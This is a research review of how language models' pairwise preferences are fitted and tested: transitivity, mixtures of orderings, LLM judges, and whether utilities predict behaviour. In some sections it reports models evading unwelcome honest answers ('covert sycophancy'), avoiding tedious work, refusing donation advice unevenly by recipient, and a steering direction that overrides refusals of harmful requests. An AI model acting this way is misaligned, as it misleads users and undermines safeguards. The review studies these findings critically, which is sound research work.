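P(i over j) = Σ π_k · [ α_k/2 + (1 − α_k) / (1 + exp(−(r_ik − r_jk))) ]

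The guessing term is there because language models often refuse to choose in hard ethical cases, or state that they are picking at random.

They summarised each fit by its effective number of orderings, the exponential of the entropy of the weights π_k. This number is 1 if one ordering has all the weight and 5 if five orderings share the weight equally. The asterisks mark fits that failed the researchers' convergence checks.

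| Model | Pedestrians | Jokes | Cities | Half-lives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 14B | 4.89 | 1.64* | 2.99 | 4.08 |
| GPT-OSS 20B | 3.86 | 2.00 | 2.18 | 1.99 |
| Qwen 3.6 35B | 2.85 | 1.00 | 1.11 | 2.97* |
| Qwen 2.5 14B | 2.81* | 1.88 | 3.03 | 4.48 |
| OLMo 3 7B | 2.43 | 3.49* | 4.86 | 1.00 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 1.93 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 1.00 | 3.12 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

Human answers about the pedestrians gave 2.57 effective orderings. The largest, with 59 per cent of the weight, protects children and pregnant women and sacrifices executives and criminals. The second, with 26 per cent, protects doctors, executives and people crossing legally, at the expense of children and pregnant women. Gemma 4 31B's single ordering resembles the first (a rank correlation of 0.68) and is unrelated to the remaining 15 per cent of the weight. The human data pool many people's answers and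 the fit doesn't use the respondents' identities, so the weights could describe either different groups of people or individuals who waver.

Combined rankings can hide such differences between language models. Suppose one model always ranks three options ABC, while another follows ABC for 70 per cent of its answers and CBA for the rest. Both have the overall ranking ABC, but any single answer from the second model has a 30 per cent chance of following the reverse ranking. Chawla and colleagues found a milder version of this with the pedestrians, where Qwen 3.6 35B and GPT-OSS 20B had similar overall rankings but disagreed in some of their component orderings. DeepSeek-R1 14B and GPT-OSS 20B had dissimilar overall rankings but some similar component orderings.

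### Predicting unseen pairs

A mixture with five sets of scores will fit any data at least as well as a single set, so the researchers also divided the pairs into five groups and predicted each group from a fit to the other four. In most cases, the mixture matched or beat a single Bradley-Terry ordering, whether or not that ordering allowed for random guessing. The largest gains were on half-lives and pedestrians.

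The gains were small or absent on jokes and cities. Chawla and colleagues attribute this to the fits having nearly one ordering, but their own estimates of the number of orderings are higher than that for five of the seven models on jokes and at least two for four models on cities. In those cases, the extra orderings did little to help predict new pairs.

The comparison also omits the most relevant alternatives. A Thurstonian model with a separate variance for each item, or a model with a cyclic term, might have predicted the unseen pairs as well as the mixture did. The gains therefore show that one Bradley-Terry scale is too rigid for some of these data, but they are weaker evidence for several orderings than if the mixture had outperformed other flexible models.

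### Confusion about Denver

The factual tasks show that a model can have several orderings without having several systems of values. Denver is the nineteenth-largest US city, but DeepSeek-R1 14B's largest component ranks it 41st of 50. Two other components, with 41 per cent of the weight between them, rank it third, almost level with New York. Triples that include Denver violated the strong form more than twice as often as the average triple. Qwen 2.5 14B was similarly inconsistent about Louisville.

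Chawla and colleagues call this "structured confusion", meaning persistent errors about particular items. They interpret the components on moral dilemmas as coherent but different sets of values. The statistical evidence is the same in both cases, and we know that DeepSeek is wrong about Denver only from the census. A model could also be confused about a pedestrian, for instance by misreading whether the crossing signal was red. Some components are hard to interpret as values, such as one from Gemma 3 12B that favors sparing pregnant women but sacrificing children in strollers.

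### What else could produce the same choices

The mixture is fitted only to counts of how often each item beat each other item, and such data often cannot identify the groups behind them (see the section on pooling). Suppose a language model has one firm ranking but guesses at random 40 per cent of the time. It picks the higher-ranked item in every pair 80 per cent of the time, 60 per cent by following the ranking and 20 per cent by guessing. A model that never guesses, but follows the ranking for 80 per cent of its answers and the exact reverse for 20 per cent, produces the same figures for any number of items. The first model has one ordering, while the second has 1.65 effective orderings. No amount of data from separate two-way questions could distinguish them, so the fitted result depends on the prior assumptions.

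The estimates are least reliable when they are high. In tests on simulated data, the method recovered up to four orderings well but did worse with five, or when random guessing dominated. DeepSeek's estimate of 4.89 on pedestrians is close to the maximum of 5. It could reflect five orderings, more than five, or irregular choices that the method approximates by using every ordering available.

In some cases the mixture doesn't explain the violations. Eight of the 28 fits to language models have an effective number of orderings of 1.00, and all eight come from data that violated the strong form. A single ordering with random guessing always satisfies the strong form, because the win rate still rises with the score difference. For the pedestrians, Gemma 4 31B had one ordering but a larger excess shortfall (3.3 points) than GPT-OSS 20B (2.6 points), which had nearly four.

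A single central ranking can also explain violations of the strong form. The model in *Utility Engineering* gives each outcome its own variance, which is enough to break the strong form without any cycle, although Chawla and colleagues count it among the models they reject, in which every item's utility varies in the same way. Cycles are stronger evidence against a single ranking, because no Thurstonian model can produce them. GPT-OSS 20B sacrificed a male athlete over a male executive, the executive over an old woman, and the old woman over the athlete. A test of the moderate form would show how many of the violations separate variances cannot explain.

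Correlated noise is another possibility, and Chawla and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot separate it from a mixture. Suppose a language model weighs a pedestrian's age against social status, and the weight on age varies smoothly from answer to answer around one typical value. The utilities of all the children would then rise and fall together. A mixture of a few separate orderings could approximate the resulting choices, even though the weight on age varied continuously. *Models for Paired Comparison Data* (Cattelan, 2012) describes a related approach that models the dependence between comparisons and can accommodate systematic intransitivity while still ranking all the items.

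Several answers from the same draw would be better evidence. If a language model adopted one ordering for a whole conversation, its choices would be transitive within each conversation but would differ between conversations. But a model that can see its earlier answers might produce the same pattern by keeping later answers consistent with them. Chawla and colleagues suggest looking for the orderings in the models' written reasoning or internal activations.

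### A direct test of mixtures

A researcher can also test whether any mixture of rankings could produce the choices, without estimating the mixture itself. Wasson, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Do large language models rank moral values?*, did this with five models, including GPT-5.2 and Gemini 2.5 Flash. The models chose the worse of two moral violations, each representing one of seven principles such as loyalty, fairness or physical care. The researchers used six sets of violations, from most to least severe, and presented each set in two orders. They read the choice probabilities directly from the models' output, which gave 60 complete tables of 21 probabilities.

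Of the 60 tables, 36 (60 per cent) satisfied weak stochastic transitivity, but only 13 (22 per cent) fitted a mixture of rankings. If each majority had gone either way at random, only about 0.24 per cent of tables would have satisfied this transitivity condition. A single ranking therefore describes the direction of most choices quite well, but mixtures of rankings usually fail to describe the strength of those choices.

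The mixture test may be too strict to measure how wrong the mixture account is. If a model picks x over y and y over z 99 per cent of the time each, the triangle inequality requires it to pick x over z at least 98 per cent of the time. A model that does so 97 per cent of the time fails, although few people would care about a shortfall of one percentage point. An earlier study, *Benchmarking the rationality of AI decision making using the transitivity axiom* (2025), took a more graded approach. It compared weak transitivity and the mixture with an unrestricted model using Bayes factors, which measure the relative support for each.

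When Wasson and colleagues averaged each model's 12 tables, four of the five models passed both tests and gave nearly the same ranking, with physical harm worst and disloyalty least bad. But for GPT-5.2, DeepSeek V3.2 and Grok 4.1 Fast, the averaged ranking matched none of the 12 separate ones. Reversing the order of presentation alone changed the ranking or the pattern of violations in 26 of 30 cases.

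Pooled data fit mixtures easily because the average of several mixtures of rankings is itself a mixture of rankings. Pooling tables that pass the test therefore always gives a table that passes, and pooling tables that fail can also give one that passes, because averaging pulls extreme probabilities towards the middle. Chawla and colleagues fitted their mixture to choices pooled over eight combinations of wording and order, so its good fit is only weak evidence that a mixture describes the choices under any one wording.

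### Why *Utility Engineering* found so few cycles

These violations are compatible with the cycle rate below 1 per cent in *Utility Engineering*, because choices can violate the strong form without forming a cycle. Statistical significance also doesn't imply a high rate of violations, since with 19,600 triples per task even a tiny average excess can be significant.

The items also differ. Most triples from a set that includes kayaks and asteroids are easy to rank, whereas a set of 50 jokes or 50 pedestrians contains many near-ties. Model size probably matters too, because the rate was below 1 per cent only for the largest models, such as Llama 3.1 405B. Of the seven models Chawla and colleagues tested, the smallest, OLMo 3 7B, had the largest excess in all four tasks. Separating these explanations would require applying both measures to the same models and items.

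### Language models as judges

Developers increasingly use language models to compare chatbot answers, but these comparisons may not fit a single ordering. In *Investigating Non-Transitivity in LLM-as-a-Judge*, Xu, Ruis and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4-Turbo and GPT-3.5-Turbo compare answers from sets of three chatbots, two answers at a time, and averaged the results over both orders of presentation. With GPT-4-Turbo as judge, the choices were non-transitive for 4.0 per cent of prompts when the chatbots differed greatly in ability and 8.5 per cent when all three were similar. GPT-3.5-Turbo's rate was above 20 per cent in every case, close to the 25 per cent expected from random choices.

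Later studies found rates between 0.8 and 15.3 per cent. Jahan and colleagues tested newer judges on long answers to questions. In *Diagnosing LLM Judge Reliability*, Gupta and Kumar (2026) had four judges compare eight summaries of each of 30 documents.

| Study | Judge | Non-transitive cases |
|---|---|---|
| Xu and colleagues | GPT-4-Turbo | 4.0–8.5% |
| Xu and colleagues | GPT-3.5-Turbo | 20.9–22.9% |
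| Jahan and colleagues | GPT-4o | 4.7% |
| Jahan and colleagues | Llama-4 | 12.2% |
| Jahan and colleagues | Gemini-2.5 | 15.3% |
| Gupta and Kumar (coherence) | Four judges | 0.8–4.1% |

Position bias causes some of these cycles. For GPT-3.5-Turbo, swapping the order of the answers changed at least one of the three verdicts on more than 96 per cent of prompts. But GPT-4-Turbo also produced cycles on prompts where swapping changed none of the three verdicts. Asking the judge to reason step by step reduced its position bias but increased the number of non-transitive choices.

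Cycles can be rare on average but common in a few documents. In Gupta and Kumar's study, between a third and a half of the documents had at least one cycle among the judgements of coherence. Even a low rate of cycles can affect that many documents, because eight summaries form 56 triples. Llama 3.1 70B's rate was 0.8 per cent, which would affect about 36 per cent of documents if the cycles were spread evenly, and it produced cycles on 33 per cent. Mistral Small's cycles were much more concentrated. Its rate of 4.1 per cent would have affected about 90 per cent of documents if spread evenly, but only half had any. On the worst document, 17 of the 56 triples were cyclic, when random choices would give 14 on average and the maximum is 20.

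Pokharel, Farabi and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs Rank?*, warn that a judge can be free of cycles and still unreliable. For example, a judge that drew a new ranking at random for each run would produce no cycles within a run, but its rankings would change between runs. They asked three small models to prioritise homeless households for housing and patients for emergency care. Llama 3 8B produced the fewest cycles on all four datasets, while Qwen2.5 7B gave the most stable rankings across runs.

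They also report that the share of cyclic triples stayed constant as the number of items grew, whereas it should fall quickly in a Bradley-Terry model with equally spaced scores. This is not evidence against Bradley-Terry, because they varied the number of items by drawing random subsets of one dataset. A random subset has the same expected share of cyclic triples as the whole, whatever process produced the choices. The share falls in their theoretical model because each new item extends the scale, which makes most triples easier to order consistently.

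Cycles on single prompts largely cancel out when researchers rank whole chatbots. Xu and colleagues found no cycles among 20 chatbots after averaging GPT-4-Turbo's verdicts over all prompts, though the averages still did not fit one scale exactly. GPT-4-Turbo, also one of the chatbots being ranked, tied with GPT-4o, which beat Claude 3 Opus 68 per cent of the time. Bradley-Terry scores would therefore imply that GPT-4-Turbo also beat Claude 68 per cent of the time, but the actual figure was 72 per cent. Such discrepancies can change the rankings when a leaderboard compares every chatbot with a single baseline, and only a fifth of the chatbots kept the same rank whichever baseline the researchers chose. Comparing every pair and fitting Bradley-Terry scores raised the rank correlation with Chatbot Arena from 0.950 to 0.964, after correcting for answer length.

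Discarding the most cyclic prompts can bring a further small improvement. In *Prompt Perturbation for Reliable LLM Evaluation over Comparison Graphs*, Huang, Sun and Yang (2026) had GPT-5 and a smaller judge compare 20 chatbots on 80 questions, each in five wordings. Wordings that produced more short cycles also produced rankings further from Chatbot Arena's. With GPT-5 as judge, keeping only the least cyclic half raised the average rank correlation with Chatbot Arena from about 0.86 to 0.89. However, this selection may favour questions on which the chatbots differ clearly, and a developer choosing between two similar chatbots needs to know about the other questions.

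## Experiments on language models: do fitted utilities predict behaviour?

Held-out accuracy measures how well a utility predicts further answers to the same kind of question. Much of the interest in language models' utilities rests on the further assumption that a model will act to bring about the outcomes it picks on a questionnaire. Researchers have tested this by asking open-ended questions, offering preferred outcomes as rewards, recording models' advice and refusals, and altering their activations.

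### Which painting to save

In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika and colleagues asked models questions without listing options, such as which one painting they would save from a fire at the Isabella Stewart Gardner Museum. They then checked whether the answer was the option with the highest fitted utility. This happened more often in more capable models, and more than 60 per cent of the time in the largest.

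How impressive that result is depends on the number of options. Guessing would score 50 per cent with two options and 10 per cent with ten. A stronger baseline would always predict the best-known option, and it might score as well as the utilities do if models usually name the museum's most famous painting. Another useful baseline is a different model's utilities, since large models' utilities resemble one another. The highest achievable score may also be below 100 per cent, because a model may name different paintings when asked twice.

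In the same paper, Mazeika and colleagues trained Llama 3.1 8B to match the choices of a simulated citizens' assembly, which raised its agreement with the assembly from 73.2 to 90.6 per cent. Its score on the open-ended test fell from 36.6 to 30.0 per cent, and they describe the tendency to maximise utility as mostly preserved. The drop would be a quarter of the model's lead over chance if each question had ten options, and more than half if it had four.

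Even a high score would only show that the model gives similar answers to two kinds of question, because the choice to save a painting is hypothetical.

### Offering models the outcomes they prefer

*When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, by Zhou and Ackerman, tests whether models do better work when success would bring about an outcome they prefer. The researchers fitted utilities for seven models, including DeepSeek V3.2, GPT-5.4 mini and Kimi K2.5, in four domains. Three domains concerned saving lives that differed by religion, nationality or animal species, and the fourth concerned political policies. The 28 fits predicted between 88.9 and 100 per cent of held-out choices, averaging 94.4 per cent.

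The models then wrote essays, grant abstracts and reports on technical incidents, and translated Chinese passages into English. Each prompt described a competition in which a sponsor would fund a particular outcome if the model's entry won. For each comparison, the model wrote one entry for an outcome from the top third of its ranking and one for an outcome from the bottom third. Three other language models compared the two entries without seeing the promised outcomes, and the majority verdict counted.

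There were 8,400 pairs of entries, 75 for each combination of model, task and domain. The judges declared a tie in more than half, leaving 3,865 with a winner. The entry written for the preferred outcome won 51.2 per cent of these (95 per cent confidence interval 48.7 to 53.6). None of the 28 combinations of model and task showed a significant advantage.

Zhou and Ackerman also changed other parts of the prompt to check that the quality of the entries could vary. The table shows how often the first version in each row won, as a percentage excluding ties.

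| Comparison | Essays | Grant abstracts | Incident reports | Translations | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| High-utility or low-utility outcome | 50.2 | 53.8 | 52.7 | 47.9 | 51.2 |
| Told to make a great effort, or not | 84.0 | 80.6 | 80.7 | 61.8 | 76.8 |
| Told it is "world-class", or "skilled" | 74.4 | 60.8 | 55.1 | 54.4 | 61.2 |
| Harmful outcome, or none mentioned | 40.8 | 29.9 | 46.9 | 44.4 | 40.5 |

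Telling the models to make an effort had a significant effect in 25 of the 28 combinations. It made the entries longer and their vocabulary rarer, and it improved qualities such as the depth of an essay's argument. Preferred outcomes did not reliably produce such changes. Letting the models reason before writing essays made no difference.

Across all pairs, a larger utility gap did not reliably predict a win for the preferred side. The tenth of pairs with the largest gaps seemed to be an exception, with the preferred side winning 57.3 per cent of the time. *Do LLMs have desires*, a post about the experiment, attributes this entirely to the policy domain. The models apparently wrote worse entries for policies they ranked very low, and their entries for favoured policies were no better than those written with no outcome specified.

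Zhou and Ackerman conclude that the elicited utilities are not "desires" that motivate behaviour as similar preferences would in people or animals. They argue that disturbing preferences found this way, such as valuing some lives more than others, are therefore not necessarily a safety concern. However, they did not test the most advanced models, and they accept that preferences could affect behaviour in other settings.

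The test provides less evidence about bias between groups than about the effect of the number of lives saved. DeepSeek V3.2's highest-ranked outcome in the religion domain was saving 1,000 Christians, and saving one Christian was among its three lowest. Many of the comparisons therefore set a large benefit against a small one. Strikingly, the larger benefit did not improve the writing, but the smaller benefit was still a good outcome. A model that worked equally hard for any harmless cause would produce the same result, and a fitted utility cannot show which causes are harmless because its zero point is arbitrary.

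### Could the tasks have missed extra effort?

The controls show that the judges could recognise better work and that the entries had room to improve. Entries written for high-utility outcomes were no better than those written with the ordinary prompt, even though the effort instruction easily improved quality. The confidence interval suggests that any effect of preferred outcomes is at most about a seventh as large as the effect of that instruction.

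The effort instruction is an imperfect comparison, though, because it directly requested a different kind of text, an essay that was not "merely adequate". A model could follow it without being motivated by anything. The harmful outcomes are a better control because they appeared in the same part of the prompt as the preferred ones, with no request to write badly. But training models to refuse harmful requests could also lower the quality of the answers they do give, so the result for harmful outcomes does not show that an attractive outcome could raise quality.

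The models may also have doubted that any sponsor existed. When a reader raised this, *Do LLMs have desires* replied that the harmful outcomes had an effect in the same fictional setting, and that the models' written reasoning rarely showed suspicion. The first point is not decisive, because a trained aversion to bioweapons might affect a model's behaviour whether or not it believed the story.

A comparison with human writers would test whether the tasks can detect ordinary motivation. If the judges could not tell entries written for prize money from unpaid entries, the tasks would be too insensitive. If they could, the absence of an effect in language models would be more informative.

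The researchers chose their tasks with this concern in mind. They first tried standard tests of science, mathematics and programming, but even a strong instruction to make an effort did not raise scores. Preferred outcomes had no effect on these tests either, but this is little evidence about whether preferences affect behaviour, since the models were apparently already doing their best.

### Preferences that affect advice but not performance

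If the tasks were sensitive enough, two explanations remain. The utilities might describe only answers to questionnaires, or the models might have preferences that influence some decisions but not how well they perform tasks. Slama, Souly and colleagues (2026) give some support to the second explanation in *When Do LLM Preferences Predict Downstream Behavior?* They measured five leading models' preferences among 72 possible donation recipients, then looked for those preferences in separate conversations.

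| Behaviour | Relation to the model's preferences |
|---|---|
| Advising a user which of two recipients to support | Rank correlation of 0.94 to 0.98 |
| Dividing $100,000 among 36 recipients | Rank correlation of 0.80 to 0.91 |
| Refusing to give donation advice | More refusals for less-preferred recipients, with correlations of 0.57 to 0.83 |
| Answering reading questions to win money for a recipient | Mixed, with differences below one percentage point |
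| Web research and cybersecurity tasks | No significant effect |

The donation advice resembles the original questionnaire, since both ask the model to pick one of two names. The refusals resemble it less, because nobody asked the models to treat recipients differently. But a controversial recipient might both rank low and trigger a trained caution about taking sides, in which case the preference would not cause the refusal. Slama and colleagues acknowledge that their correlations do not establish causation.

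On the reading questions, two models did slightly better when a correct answer would benefit a preferred recipient. In one, accuracy rose from 88.9 per cent for the least-preferred recipients to 89.5 per cent for the most-preferred, or about 64 more correct answers out of 9,427. Another model showed the opposite pattern, and two showed no relationship. The web and cybersecurity tests used only ten recipients per model, so they could have missed a small effect.

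Slama and colleagues suggest that training models to be helpful may suppress the influence of preferences on performance. If so, preferences should affect performance more in models with less of this training. Alternatively, the preferences may be shallow associations from the training data, strong enough to settle a model's choice between two names but too weak to affect its performance.

A different experiment could test whether fitted utilities reflect a model's preferences or only how it answers questionnaires. The model would choose between two equally difficult jobs, each benefiting a different cause, without being asked which cause it prefers. If the utilities predicted its choice of job but not the quality of its work, the model would have preferences that do not increase its effort. If they predicted neither, it would be more plausible that they reflect only questionnaire answers.

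### Choosing a task and then doing it

*AI Revealed Preferences* comes close to this design by requiring models to carry out the task they choose. Its 20 models tended to avoid tedious work. Given a choice between a task and a version twice as long, they chose the shorter one more often for jobs such as alphabetical sorting than for creative ones such as writing metaphors, even when both kinds of task involved the same amount of text. More capable models showed this tendency more strongly.

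The models also avoided questions where an honest answer would be unwelcome. The average penalty was 310 Elo points, which would give such a question about a 14 per cent chance of being chosen over an otherwise similar one. The researchers call this "covert sycophancy", since the model avoids an awkward truth by answering a different question, and an ordinary test of flattery would miss it.

In another part of the study, the models had "free time" to write whatever they liked, and the researchers used a language model to write questions that would elicit similar writing. Nearly every model preferred these questions to real ones from the website Quora. This suggests that free behaviour and forced choices agree, but the models also preferred well-written questions, so part of the preference may be for the new questions' style.

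These choices have consequences in the sense that the model must do the work it chooses. But the researchers fitted the utilities to those same choices, so the study does not show that utilities from hypothetical questions would have predicted them. Nor does it show that the model cares about the work it gets, since the instructions require it to write its choice on the first line and then continue with that task.

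### Stated principles and inferred costs

Economists distinguish stated preferences, which people report, from revealed preferences, which researchers infer from their choices. Studies of language models apply this distinction differently. Gu, Wang and Han, in *Alignment Revisited* (2025), treat a model's general principles as stated preferences and its choices in concrete scenarios as revealed preferences. For example, a model might say whether sacrificing one person to save five is acceptable, then decide whether to divert a particular trolley. *AI Revealed Preferences* objects that the trolley choice is hypothetical, so both answers are stated preferences.

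The size of the gap also depends on the answer options. *Mind the Gap* (2026) compares models' rankings of abstract values with their choices in scenarios. Letting models give neutral answers about the abstract values brought the two much closer together, probably because it removed comparisons on which the model had no firm view. When models could give neutral answers in the scenarios, many consistently answered "Depends" or "Equal Preference", and the correlation between rankings and choices fell to around zero or below. A low correlation can therefore reflect a lack of firm choices as well as a conflict between stated values and choices.

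Medical decisions allow a more exact comparison. In *Can Revealed Preferences Clarify LLM Alignment and Steering?*, Yamin, Tang and colleagues (2026) asked four models to diagnose a patient as ill or healthy, or to defer the decision. They separately asked each model for the probability of illness, then inferred how heavily it weighed a missed illness, a false alarm and a deferral. For example, if a missed illness is five times as bad as a false alarm and deferring is not an option, the best policy is to diagnose illness whenever its probability exceeds one in six.

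The costs that the models described in general terms implied the decision the models made in only 24 to 58 per cent of cases, while the inferred costs did so in 61 to 82 per cent. The comparison favours the inferred costs, because the researchers fitted them to the same decisions they used to measure the match. Some models also deferred almost every time, and a rule of always deferring would predict those models' decisions well.

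A harder test is whether the inferred costs still apply when the prompt changes. When Yamin and colleagues added the true probability of illness to the prompt, the decisions became more consistent but implied different costs, with a higher cost for deferral. Predictions based on the original costs had a weak negative correlation (−0.26) with the actual improvement. The fitted costs described decisions under one prompt reasonably well but did not predict the effect of better information.

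*Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models* (2026) tests the same kind of transfer in games. The researchers fitted preferences to models' answers to separate questions, then predicted the outcome of each game's last round, when there are no later moves to plan for. The predictions were most consistently wrong about the model's own monetary payoff. Errors about the partner's payoff and the environment varied with the game and the model.

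### Reading utilities from activations

Linear probes can predict a model's utilities from its internal activations, but this does not show that the model uses those utilities when it chooses. A probe might only be detecting what a task is about, such as mathematics or something harmful.

Gilg, Beckmann and colleagues (2026), in *Probing Persona-Dependent Preferences in Language Models*, tried to rule this out. They fitted utilities to choices among thousands of tasks by Gemma-3-27B and Qwen-3.5-122B, then trained probes to predict those utilities. On new tasks, the correlation between predicted and fitted utilities was 0.87 for Gemma and 0.94 for Qwen. The correlation remained high (0.83 and 0.87) on topics left out of training. The probes did better than a similar predictor that used a separate model's representation of the text.

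The probe's output also changed with the model's role. When Gemma was in its usual role as an assistant, the probe scored harmful tasks below harmless ones. When the prompt gave Gemma an evil persona, the probe scored the harmful tasks higher, although the predictor based on text alone still scored them lower. The probe therefore reflects the model's current role as well as the content of the task.

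A reader of an earlier report on this work, *Models have linear representations of what tasks they like*, suggested comparing probes trained on different models' activations. If a probe detects a model's own preferences, one trained on that model's activations should predict them better than one trained on another model's. Otherwise, the probe may simply be using a better description of the tasks.

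To test whether the quantity drives choice, Gilg and colleagues added the probe's direction to Gemma's activations for one task and subtracted it for the other. Depending on the sign and strength of the change, Gemma chose the first task from about 1 to 99 per cent of the time, while random directions of the same size had no effect. The methods they tried on Qwen produced no comparable effect, even though its probe predicted utilities more accurately. They suggest that Qwen's architecture, which uses different parts of the network for different inputs, may explain the difference.

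Even the Gemma result does not show that the model normally uses this direction to choose. Several unrelated directions predicted its utilities about as well in the original setting, and artificially pushing the model's activity along a direction can have effects that ordinary activity does not. The same direction also separated true statements from false ones and could override refusals of harmful requests, so it may represent approval or willingness more broadly.

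Researchers could also combine the intervention with the writing competition by adding the direction only to the words that describe the sponsor's outcome. If the essays improved, this would show that a favourable evaluation can lead the model to produce better work, and researchers would then need to explain why its ordinary preferences do not have this effect.
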